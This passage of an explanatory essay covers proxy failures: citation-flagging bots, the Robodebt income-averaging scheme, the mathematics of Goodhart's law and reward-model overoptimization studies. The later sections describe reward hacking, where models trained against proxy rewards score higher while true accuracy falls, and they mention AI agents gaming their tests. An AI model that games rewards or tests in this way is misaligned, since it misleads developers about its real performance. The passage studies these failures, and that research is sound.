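The timing of *B*(*t*) matters. Suppose the bot tags a citation after three years and an editor removes it a month later. Treating the citation as tagged throughout would count the three years before the tag as time when the tag failed to work. Statisticians call this immortal time bias, because a tagged citation must have survived unrepaired until the bot reached it. Shi and colleagues avoided it by splitting each tagged citation's history at the time the tag was added.

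That makes the comparison fairer, but it can't show that the tags caused the faster repairs, because nobody assigned them at random. The bot ran for a few months in 2019 and was running again in the months before the data ended in October 2024. The model measures time from when each citation began to need repair and has no variable for the calendar year. If editors were generally paying more attention to retractions by 2024, some repairs they would have made anyway would look like an effect of the tags.

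The tagged citations may also have differed from the rest. The bot needs an identifier it can read, and pages with carefully formatted references may have more careful editors. News of a retraction could also reach an editor at about the same time as it reached the database, and so lead to both the tag and the repair. Shi and colleagues mostly call their results associations, but they also write that tools like RetractionBot "significantly accelerate the correction process", a causal claim that their data can't establish.

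Even so, the tags probably help. They give editors a list of specific citations to review, whereas having more people edit a page had no detectable effect (hazard ratio 1.05, interval 0.92 to 1.21). The bot's operators could measure the tags' effect properly by delaying them on a random half of new matches for six months, much as the Oxford group sent no emails about half of its retracted papers. Some readers would go without a warning during the delay, though.

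### When a flag can lead to a retraction

Toulouse computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac applies a similar rule to the scientific literature with his Feet of Clay detector, which lists articles that cite even one retracted, removed or withdrawn paper. It also looks for references that are under an expression of concern or that his other detectors have flagged. By February 2026 the project had found 1.12 million papers that together cited about 12,000 annulled studies, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Retract papers based on flawed citations,’ urges integrity tsar* (2026).

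The tool's page, Problematic Paper Screener's *‘Feet of Clay’ Detector*, says both that the listed articles "may be unreliable" and that they are "likely to be unreliable". One bad reference can justify the first wording but hardly the second. In a *Nature* report quoted on Slashdot, Cabanac said he isn't accusing anybody of doing something wrong. His page asks users to report false positives and to post true positives on PubPeer, a website for public comments on published research.

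But Cabanac also wants some of these flags to lead to retractions. He told Times Higher Education that authors should be more willing to request retraction of their own papers when the studies they relied on turn out to be fraudulent. He thinks publishers should do more to remove papers that cite several retracted studies. Springer Nature recently retracted a book chapter on lung cancer two months after publishing it, because 64 of the studies it cited had been retracted or were under an expression of concern. The chapter's authors disagreed.

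With 64 such references, probably little of the chapter could have survived. Most cases are probably less clear. A reader commenting on the article objected that a retraction must depend on how a paper uses the cited work. The detector finds the citation, but someone still has to read the paper to learn how it uses that work.

The case of Marcel Dinger, dean of science at the University of Sydney, shows how hard it can be to agree on the answer. He co-authored five papers that each cited several retracted studies. In May 2024 Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates problems in published research, flagged all five on PubPeer. He credited the Problematic Paper Screener, the website that includes Feet of Clay, with helping him find them. Dinger sent the journals proposed corrections the next month. In May 2025 the *Journal of Drug Targeting* retracted one of the papers, a 2021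 review, against the authors' wishes.

Dinger told Retraction Watch that a correction was enough because the retracted references didn't affect the paper's conclusions (*University dean’s attempt to correct a paper turns into a retraction*, 2025). The publisher, Taylor & Francis, gave a broader reason for the retraction. It started investigating after outsiders, and later one of the authors, raised concerns about the retracted references. It then found problems with the "relevance and accuracy of other references", and the editors lost confidence in the paper's content.

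Dinger said the journal never told the authors what was wrong with those other references, so they couldn't assess the decision. Mohammad Taheri, a co-author of all five papers, denied that any of the citations were irrelevant. Nearly 100 of Taheri's papers have comments on PubPeer. That might lead an editor to check more closely, but it doesn't show that this paper deserved retraction.

Outsiders can't tell whether Taylor & Francis or Dinger is right, because the publisher hasn't said which references it meant. If Taylor & Francis is right, the flag led its editors to a paper with deeper problems, which is about the best a crude rule can do. If Dinger is right, a paper with sound conclusions lost its standing when a correction would have been enough. The flag alone settled very little, since one of the other four papers received a long correction in December 2024, with its authors' agreement,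 and three still had no notice in July 2025.

A Wikipedia editor who thinks another editor was wrong to remove a citation can find the change and undo it within a minute, an option Dinger and his co-authors did not have.

Cochrane has since added a step between flagging one of its own reviews and retracting it. When a review includes a study that a journal has retracted, Cochrane posts an editorial note on the review and asks the authors to assess the impact. Its editors then decide whether removing the study would change the review's findings and conclusions. Cochrane says a review may need to be retracted if the editors have lost confidence in its results. Retraction Watch reports that Cochrane hopes to automate more of the process, such as posting the notes and alerting authors. The authors would still have to work out what the retracted study contributed to their review.

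## Robodebt: averaging incomes to find welfare overpayments

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme in which the Australian government used people's annual tax records to decide that it had overpaid them welfare benefits. It ran under several names from early 2015 to late 2019, according to Services Australia, the agency that now pays those benefits. A Wikipedia article stays as it was if nobody acts on a RetractionBot tag, but the government could decide that someone who didn't answer a Robodebt letter owed it thousands of dollars.

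Australian law requires benefits to be calculated separately for each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings for each fortnight, and the benefit falls as earnings rise above a certain amount. Employers also report wages to the tax office, but they report a total and may date it only to the tax year. The Department of Human Services compared the two sets of figures to find people who had under-reported their earnings.

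The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, established how this worked. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the overview from her report. The program asked the recipient to go online and explain any mismatch. If the recipient didn't reply, couldn't account for the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the program divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the employer's period. It then recalculated each fortnight's benefit from the averaged income and counted anything the person had received above that amount as a debt.

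### A worked example

In a simplified case, a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the tax year, then loses the job and lives on benefits for the other half, earning nothing. They report all of this truthfully. Suppose the benefit falls by 60 cents for each dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
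| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct cut to the benefit | No benefit paid | A$0 |
| Cut according to the averaging rule | No benefit paid | A$510 |

The year's wages come to A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. The rule therefore cuts the benefit by 0.6 × (1,000 − 150) = A$510 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, this gives a calculated overpayment of A$6,630, although the person owes nothing. Robodebt also added a 10% penalty to debts, which would bring the bill to A$7,293.

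More generally, suppose someone earns *w* a fortnight for *m* fortnights and spends the rest of the year on benefits with no income. As long as the averaged income is above A$150, the invented debt is

*D* = (26 − *m*) × 0.6 × (*mw*/26 − 150).

With *w* at A$2,000, six fortnights of work produce a false debt of about A$3,740, and 20 fortnights produce about A$5,000. Somebody who works all 26 has no false debt. False debts are largest for people who split the year roughly evenly between work and benefits. Students often have a similar split because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out.

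The rule gives the right answer for anyone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It would also have worked in the example if the employer had given the real dates of the job, because the program would then have averaged the wages over only those 13 fortnights. The rule can also miss real overpayments. If someone on benefits all year earned A$3,900 in a single fortnight and hid it, their average income would be A$150 a fortnight, and the program would calculate no debt.

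Logging on might not have helped the person in the example. They would have seen a correct total of A$26,000 from their old employer and might well have confirmed it. The Royal Commission found that people who did this had no warning that the department would average the figure and use it to raise a debt.

Nobody was trying to beat this rule. Like AOL's block on Scunthorpe, it was wrong from its first day.

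### What staff did with a mismatch before

Before 2015 a mismatch was a reason to investigate. Each year the department picked about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and a high likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer required the employer to supply detailed pay records. The department could raise a debt only after this investigation.

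The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a later investigation of six people involved in the scheme, found that staff had long averaged incomes "as a last resort" when a thorough search had turned up too little information. In the worked example, one payslip or one call to the employer would have shown when the job ended, so staff would not have needed to average the income.

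Robodebt kept income averaging, previously a last resort, but dropped the search for evidence that used to come before it. The employer's total now counted as the main evidence of a person's income unless that person could disprove it. To keep costs down, the department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters, and compliance officers had instructions to send people back to the website.

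So recipients had to prove what they had earned in particular fortnights up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and others were unhelpful. Some people didn't want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

Many others never saw the letter. The department sent it to the postal or online address on file, which for former recipients could be years out of date. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people got in touch, so the department had good reason to expect averaging to decide most cases. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system, according to the department's figures in barnoldlaw.

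The program treated a missing reply as proof of what somebody had earned in 2011, although it was not evidence of their income. By law, the penalty also required proof that the recipient had failed to report a change in income, but the department seems to have assumed this whenever averaging produced a debt.

### The government's case for the scheme

The department had far more mismatches than its staff could check. In a November 2014 email quoted by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, an official wrote that 260,000 people had mismatches for the 2013–14 tax year and that there were resources to review about 30,000 of them. The proposal covered 866,857 mismatches from the three previous tax years. Officials argued that an online process could clear this backlog and spare recipients and employers a lot of paperwork. A draft brief in January 2015 estimated that the process would save or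 recover A$1.2 billion.

They also defended averaging on the grounds that staff already used it and recipients would get a chance to correct the figures first. Two of the officials who developed the proposal, Jason Ryman and Scott Britton, saw no difference in principle between the existing averaging and the automated version. The Royal Commission and the National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that the two officials honestly believed this.

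A government that ties benefits to income needs some way to check incomes, and some of the mismatches were surely real overpayments. But a mismatch didn't prove a debt, and the savings estimate relied heavily on the assumption that so many mismatches must include a large amount of recoverable money. Staff had already reviewed the most suspicious files from each year, and the Royal Commission thought those files had probably yielded most of what could be recovered. Large overpayments were therefore probably less common in the remaining files.

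The department's own tests should have raised doubts. One analysis found an overpayment in 94% of cases from 2010–11, but it had used averaged incomes to find them. False overpayments increase a savings estimate just as real ones do. Another document from December 2014 recorded that averaging increased debts by 13.06%. That figure is an average, so it could include many people whose debts were about right and some, like the person in the example, whose whole debt was false.

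### Refunds, rulings and compensation

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income. The government announced on 19 November that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone. It then settled a case brought by a recipient named Amato, and the Federal Court declared that a decision-maker could not conclude from averaged income information that a debt existed.

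In 2020 the government agreed to refund or cancel every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of just under A$2,000 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. Scott Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised for the scheme in June, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024). As minister for social services, he had taken the proposal to Cabinet in 2015.

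Counts of the people affected vary. The Prime Minister of Australia's 2023 statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. The Australian Greens party's page *Robodebt* gives 453,000 people with debts against them. The count of 381,000 people who got refunds leaves out anyone who received a demand and never paid.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, found that the scheme's use of averaging was inaccurate and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act. Its report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Families on very little money received demands at Christmas, and some people first learned of their debt from a debt collector. By January 2017 newspapers had also reported a young man's suicide.

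The first class action ended in 2021 with a settlement of A$112 million, including legal costs. The government also consented to declarations that some of its decisions were invalid, as the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement for the failures of the Robodebt system* explains. The settlement came before the Royal Commission, so it couldn't reflect the commission's evidence. The claimants' lawyers appealed in September 2024.

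The Federal Court approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the government will pay another A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the payments. The total of up to A$548.5 million matches the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). SBS reported that about 125,000 people had registered, so the compensation averages about A$3,800 each. Those who chose a fixed payment should get it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

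The government also planned a law to exempt the compensation from tax and from benefit income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Without an exemption, the payments might count as income and reduce a claimant's benefit.

The scheme fell far short of its promised savings. The Australian Greens cite the Royal Commission's estimate that it cost the government A$565 million net. The new settlement could roughly double that cost.

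### Averaging or the missing search?

Staff had averaged incomes for more than 30 years without causing a scandal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says that they had apparently overestimated people's fortnightly income in only a few cases, and that there were few complaints, if any. This is weak evidence that averaging was accurate, since somebody with a slightly wrong debt may never find out. But staff averaged only after looking for better information, so relatively few people were exposed to the error.

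The department's experience suggests that the fault lay in the averaging rule rather than in taking people out of the process. An officer who applies the rule to the same annual total will get the same A$6,630 as the program does. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of Robodebt, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data to raise a debt when nobody replied. Later the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries, but the averaging continued.

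The old process protected people because someone found the missing facts. A better formula could not have replaced that work, because it would still have had to guess from the annual total when the person earned the money. A total of A$26,000 could come from steady wages all year, from six months of work and six months without, or from many other patterns.

Automation increased the scale of the scheme. In September 2016 it went from a trial on about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, contacting about as many people each week as staff had previously reviewed in a year. The department rushed the launch without properly evaluating the pilot, and some of the harm came from ordinary software faults. For instance, when the program failed to match an employer's name, it could count the same wages twice.

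The department could have automated the matching and still had an officer contact the employer whenever a letter went unanswered. That would probably have prevented most of the false debts. It would also have destroyed the business case, because the predicted savings depended on using almost no staff. Some mismatches would have gone unchecked, as they always had, and some people would have kept money they weren't entitled to.

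### The warnings

Officials knew about the problem before the scheme started. In November 2014 a policy adviser at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, wrote that the method was "flawed" because the law assesses employment income fortnightly. He couldn't see how anyone would defend such a debt in court. A lawyer in the same department gave a more cautious warning the next month. A ministerial brief in February 2015 said the scheme would need a change in the law, but the proposal that reached Cabinet in March didn't mention averaging and said no new law was necessary.

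The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging. It also found that in 2017 Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct but didn't refer either official for prosecution, because there wasn't enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. It cleared the other four people, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who had headed Human Services.

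The two inquiries disagree about how much of this was dishonest. The Royal Commission didn't find it credible that anyone closely involved could have thought averaging was no longer part of the plan, and wrote of "dishonesty and collusion", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The later investigation heard further evidence and attributed more of it to haste and to the compliance branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, says the later investigation supports his evidence that averaging was a longstanding practice. He has a point about the history, but the longstanding practice included a search for payslips, which Robodebt dropped.

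The government could less plausibly claim ignorance after the end of 2016. In December the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare groups, wrote to the minister for human services and explained that averaging was producing false debts. By January newspapers had published many examples. The Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point. Instead, ministers defended it, and after April 2017 they could cite a report in which the Ombudsman said he was satisfied that the scheme raised accurate debts based on the available information.

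Some recipients appealed to a tribunal and won because averaging couldn't prove a debt. The department recalculated those people's debts from other evidence and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so people who appealed later couldn't easily find out that others had won. In August 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that the averaging wasn't permissible. The draft never became a final opinion, and averaging continued for another 15 months.

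iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of the program as "extremely rigid", because its rules stayed in place until a person changed them. The people who could have changed them had the evidence for nearly three years. In January 2017, about 99,000 people had debts from the online system's averaging, and the government eventually refunded 381,000 people. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first excludes the 2015 pilots and the manual version, but they suggest that most of the false debts came after the warnings were public. The averaging rule explains why the debts were wrong, and dropping the search explains why there were so many so quickly. The decision to continue probably accounts for more of the victims than either would have produced by early 2017.

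The National Anti-Corruption Commission thinks competent, independent legal advice before the Cabinet decision would very likely have stopped the scheme unless the law was changed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that new policy proposals include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation, and the government says it has done this. The Royal Commission also recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to challenge them and let independent experts examine the rules. Robodebt's notices didn't explain how the program had calculated a debt. If the department had published the averaging rule in 2015, an outsider could have found the fault with a single example like the one above.

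## When selecting by a proxy stops helping

Robodebt's averaging rule gave wrong answers from the start. Other proxies work well until someone relies on them too heavily. An employer who interviews the top ten of a hundred applicants by test score will probably meet ten good candidates. An employer who picks the single top scorer out of a million might get someone brilliant, or someone whose test was marked wrongly. Which is more likely depends mostly on what kind of errors the test makes, and in simple cases mathematicians can work it out.

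Write an item's score as

*M* = *G* + *e*,

where *G* is its true worth, judged by the goal, and *e* is the error in the score. Suppose *G* and *e* both average zero and follow normal distributions (bell curves). Suppose also that they are independent, so good items are no more likely than bad ones to get a lucky error. The expected worth of an item that scores *m* is then

E[*G* | *M* = *m*] = *m* × Var(*G*) ÷ (Var(*G*) + Var(*e*)).

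Var stands for variance, a measure of spread. When the distributions are normal, the average worth at each score lies on a straight line through zero. Its slope is the covariance of *G* and *M* (how far they vary together) divided by Var(*M*). Because the error is independent of *G*, the covariance is Var(*G*), and Var(*M*) is Var(*G*) + Var(*e*).

If worth and error have equal variances, the fraction is one half, and an item scoring 4 has an expected worth of 2. Worth and error then have the same distribution, so each contributes half of the 4 on average. If the error has three times the variance of the worth, the same item has an expected worth of 1.

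The next table shows what happens when someone picks the top scorer from larger and larger groups, with both variances equal to 1.

| Items to choose from | Average score of the winner | Average worth of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The winner is always worth half its score, so its worth and the gap between the two both grow with the size of the group. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that if this were the only effect, a higher score would always mean a higher expected worth. More selection would bring smaller and smaller gains but never do harm.

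Selection can work even when the proxy is imperfect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of an error that is the same for every item. All the scores are wrong, but they rank the items correctly, so the top scorer is still the best item.

Other errors can rank worse items above better ones. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give an example in which worth has variance 1 and the error is either +10 or −10 with equal probability. An item scoring 9 is almost certainly worth −1, because otherwise it would be worth 19. An item scoring −8 is almost certainly worth 2. Anyone who knows how the errors arise can correct for them and choose the second item, but choosing the higher score gives the worse one.

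### Why the tail of the error matters

The tail of a distribution describes how often extreme values occur. Normal distributions have light tails, so very large errors almost never occur. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law, very large errors are still rare, but they occur much more often.

Suppose a college marks 100,000 essays accurately, except that a software fault adds 1,000 points to 100 essays chosen at random. If the college gives prizes to the top 1,000, it rewards 900 very good essays and 100 random ones. If it gives prizes only to the top 100, every prize goes to a random essay, and the winners are no better than average. Being more selective makes the result worse, even though the errors are unrelated to the essays' quality.

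In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out when selecting by a proxy stops helping. They keep only the items with the highest scores and ask whether score and worth are still correlated among them. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, the correlation falls to about zero and further selection is useless. In the strong form it becomes negative, and further selection does harm.

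In their example of the weak form, worth is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error is independent of worth and follows an exponential distribution. If an exponential error is known to exceed some amount, the expected excess is the same whatever that amount is. Once scores pass 1, the highest possible worth, a higher score therefore gives no further information about an item's worth. If the average error is 0.1, the expected worth of any item scoring above 1 is about 0.90.

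With the same spread of worth but a power-law error, the strong form occurs. As the cut-off rises, expected worth increases at first, then falls back towards 0.5, the value that random picking would give. A poor item needs a larger error than a good one to pass the cut-off. With a power law, the larger the error an item needs, the further it tends to overshoot, so among the items that pass, the poor ones tend to have higher scores.

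When worth and error are both normally distributed, the correlation between score and worth among top scorers also approaches zero, but extremely slowly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a very weak form of Goodhart's law. If worth has a heavier tail than error, the score remains an excellent guide, because an extreme score probably comes from an extremely good item.

Selecting by a proxy can backfire even when the proxy correlates highly with the goal across all items. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that keeping fewer than about half the items can be counterproductive at a correlation of 0.9. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

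### When errors depend on worth

Those results mostly assume that errors are independent of worth, which is often unrealistic. A dishonest applicant, for example, may be both worse at the job and better at inflating a CV. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They also examine expected worth directly and distinguish four outcomes as the cut-off rises.

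| Outcome | Link between score and worth among the top items | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Fades to zero | Still rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

The normal case in the first table is benign because worth keeps rising without limit even as the correlation fades. The 2025 definition of "strong" is stricter than the 2024 one. The college's prizes would meet the 2024 definition, because extra selection did harm, but not the 2025 definition, because the winners were average rather than the worst.

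For normal distributions, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that at high cut-offs the fraction in the first formula becomes

(Var(*G*) + *C*) ÷ (Var(*G*) + Var(*e*) + 2*C*),

where *C* is the covariance of worth and error. They show that expected worth still rises as long as worth varies more than error does. That condition is important. If Var(*G*) is 1, Var(*e*) is 4 and *C* is −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so an item scoring 4 is expected to be worth −1. Here worse items tend to get more flattering errors, and the errors are large enough to outweigh the differences in worth. Selection then does harm from the start, without any heavy tail.

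They also construct a heavy-tailed example in which the worst items are the most likely to get huge errors. As the cut-off rises, expected worth falls toward zero, the lowest value it can take. Doubling the cut-off divides expected worth by four in one version and by sixteen in another with a lighter tail. A heavier tail is therefore not always worse, because the result also depends on which items get the huge errors.

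### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant classify Goodhart effects by what causes the proxy and the goal to diverge. They call the shortfall in the first formula regressional, and it happens with any imperfect proxy. For example, a basketball coach who picks players by height alone gets a team whose skill is above average, but not as far above average as its height.

In the extremal kind, selection reaches a range where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. For example, wind speed depends on height in a regular way near the ground, but the relationship changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so a rule learned at low altitude is wrong there.

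Causal effects occur when someone changes the proxy directly and the goal doesn't change with it. People carry umbrellas on rainy days, but carrying one won't make it rain.

The adversarial kind of proxy failure requires someone else with a different aim. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

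According to Demski and Garrabrant, the four kinds of proxy failure tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation, in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. A proxy that has so far been only slightly inaccurate may therefore fail quite differently when someone optimises for it more strongly.

They also describe quantilization, a way to limit the damage. You pick at random from the top-scoring fraction *f* of a set of options you have reason to trust, instead of taking the top scorer. If the scores in that set overestimate worth by at most *c* on average, your pick's score overestimates by at most *c*/*f* on average. With *c* at 0.1, choosing from the top 10% limits the expected overestimate to 1, while choosing from the top 1% limits it only to 10. This works only if you have a trusted set and a good estimate of its average error, and it gives up some of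 the best options as well as the worst.

### The reward-model experiment

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured how a proxy fails when a computer program selects by it. They used reward models, which are language models trained on choices between pairs of answers. A reward model predicts how much a person would like a new answer, and developers use that prediction as a proxy for human approval when they train chatbots.

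Having people judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) instead. They treated its scores, the "gold" reward, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used 90% of those pairs to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

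They then optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the one the proxy scores highest is kept. In reinforcement learning, a training program repeatedly adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher on the proxy. They measured how far each method had moved the answers from the original model's using *d*, the square root of a standard measure called the KL divergence.

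As *d* grew, the proxy reward kept climbing, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Two curves fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

*R* is the gain in gold reward over the original model, *α* describes the early benefit and *β* the damage that builds up later. For best-of-*n*, the gain is largest at *d* = *α*/2*β* and is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it is gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. (The second curve doesn't hold near the start, where its slope would be infinite.)

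The researchers chose the best-of-*n* curve using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it at values up to 60,000. That is better evidence than a fit to the data used to choose the curve, but *d* grows so slowly with *n* that sampling 60 times as many answers increased *d* by only about 30%.

Larger proxy models had a lower *β*, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, and with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A penalty for moving too far from the original model, a common safeguard, helped no more in this experiment than stopping early would have.

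The first formula can't explain the fall, because it predicts that worth always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall to the extremal mechanism. For instance, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the proxy might learn to score them higher, and optimisation would then produce answers far longer than any in that data. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

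Heavy-tailed errors are another possible cause. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that with such errors, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model, even if a penalty keeps it close to the original. But the reward models tested in the paper appeared to have light-tailed errors. If the proxies in the OpenAI experiment were similar, the fall probably came from errors that depended on features of the answer, such as its length.

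### Replacing the stand-in

The experiment shows that small models stop agreeing with a larger one when a program optimises against them, but not how much people would have liked the answers. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is leaving out the difference between the labels and what people want. People who label answers may choose ones that only look good, and a fixed model can't show how much that would matter.

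Later studies changed the stand-in or the training method. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The curve found for reinforcement learning also fit their results, with the language model GPT-4 judging the answers.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a language model trained on checklist scores for medical answers. Its score on a separate medical benchmark, the gold score, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of training and fell to roughly 28% by step 600, while the checklist score rose to 72%. In a parallel test on science questions, the gold score fell much further, dropping 22 points from its peak.

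*Better Call Reward* (2026) checked a model trained on legal questions against correct answers instead of using a judging model. On 320 questions kept out of training, 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right, a loss of 43 percentage points in accuracy. The answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. At the three early checkpoints reported, accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions was already falling, from 50% to 44% to 33%, while the proxy reward rose. A drop in accuracy is stronger evidence of real harm than a drop in another model's score, but this evidence comes from a single training run, and the checkpoints show no early improvement.

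Rising and then falling is therefore only one possible pattern. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) that also identifies steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. The college's essays could follow another pattern, in which quality rises, falls and rises again. If the college gave a single prize to the top scorer, it would pick the best of the 100 essays with the fault, which would probably be very good.

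More human feedback delays the problem, but each further delay takes a larger increase in feedback. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the best-of-*n* experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In its theory, the amount of optimisation worth doing grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million would roughly double it. The best achievable gain grew even more slowly, with the square root of that logarithm. The square root fitted the results extremely well, though for the smallest proxy the plain logarithm fitted almost as well (0.990 against 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit). This study also left human preferences for future work.

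Developers can also collect new feedback on the optimised answers and retrain the reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows the damage, but each round brings a smaller improvement.

Stopping at the peak would be better still, but that requires knowing where it is. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that in their model a sufficiently capable optimiser does catastrophic harm unless its proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the goal. They also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law, that some proxy still improves on the present if the optimiser using it has limited enough capabilities. Their proof doesn't show developers where to set the limit. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in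 advance.

That seems too strong for a narrow task where someone can check a sample of results against the goal at each stage and stop when the results get worse. It is more convincing for general-purpose systems, whose developers often have no reliable measure of the goal. In the OpenAI experiment, the researchers could see the peak because they could score any output with the gold model.

### Does a fixed rule count?

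RetractoBot applies the same rule to every citation whatever the result, rather than searching for something that scores well. One could therefore object that its errors are plain misspecification, meaning that someone wrote down the wrong rule, and have nothing to do with Goodhart's law. Maier and colleagues similarly define misspecification as the difference between what developers intend and the objective they write down, and use Goodhart's law to describe what strong optimisation does to that difference.

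Others use the term more broadly. Krakovna and Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, treat mistakes in defining an AI system's purpose as forms of the law. Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model gives this view some support, because in it just keeping everything that scores above a threshold creates enough selection pressure for regressional and extremal effects.

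A spam filter that blocks every message above a certain score does this. The ordinary messages it blocks are the ones whose scores are too high by chance, much as luck accounts for half the score of the top scorers in the first table. But on this reading, nearly every false positive is a Goodhart effect, so the term no longer distinguishes between a filter that was always inaccurate and one that people have learned to beat.

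A better reply to the objection is that pressure can come from the people around a fixed rule. Somebody may try many versions and keep whichever does best on a test, which is optimisation even though each version is fixed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated this with a program that recommends content and adjusts it according to the user's replies. They drew 100,000 versions that differed only in the size of the adjustments. Their measure of user satisfaction underestimated how quickly people get hooked on what they have already seen, but its correlation with true satisfaction was still 0.8.

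The version with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986. The version with the highest true satisfaction scored 56,539. None of the versions involved machine learning. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say the example isn't compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows how a modest error in specifying a measure can lead to a very bad choice when someone selects strongly enough by that measure.

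Pressure can also come from people who have to pass the check. Abusers in the invented forum replaced letters with symbols to get past a filter that never changed, and real abusers used "Googles" as a code word to do the same. These are adversarial Goodhart effects, even though neither filter optimised anything. AI agents that game their tests are another example.

The objection is right about most of the earlier cases. The mistakes made by RetractoBot, AOL's filter and the Pentagon's word search were plain misspecification, as were RetractionBot's tags on Cochrane reviews. Robodebt's averaging was too, although anyone choosing between such schemes by their estimated savings would tend to pick the ones that produced false debts.

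Cabanac's Feet of Clay detector could move from one group to the other. At present it mostly produces a list for people to check. If journals automatically retracted papers with flagged references, authors would have a strong reason to delete those references and keep the claims that rested on them. The detector would then flag fewer papers, but the literature would be no more reliable.

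## Language models as checkers: retracted papers and hidden instructions
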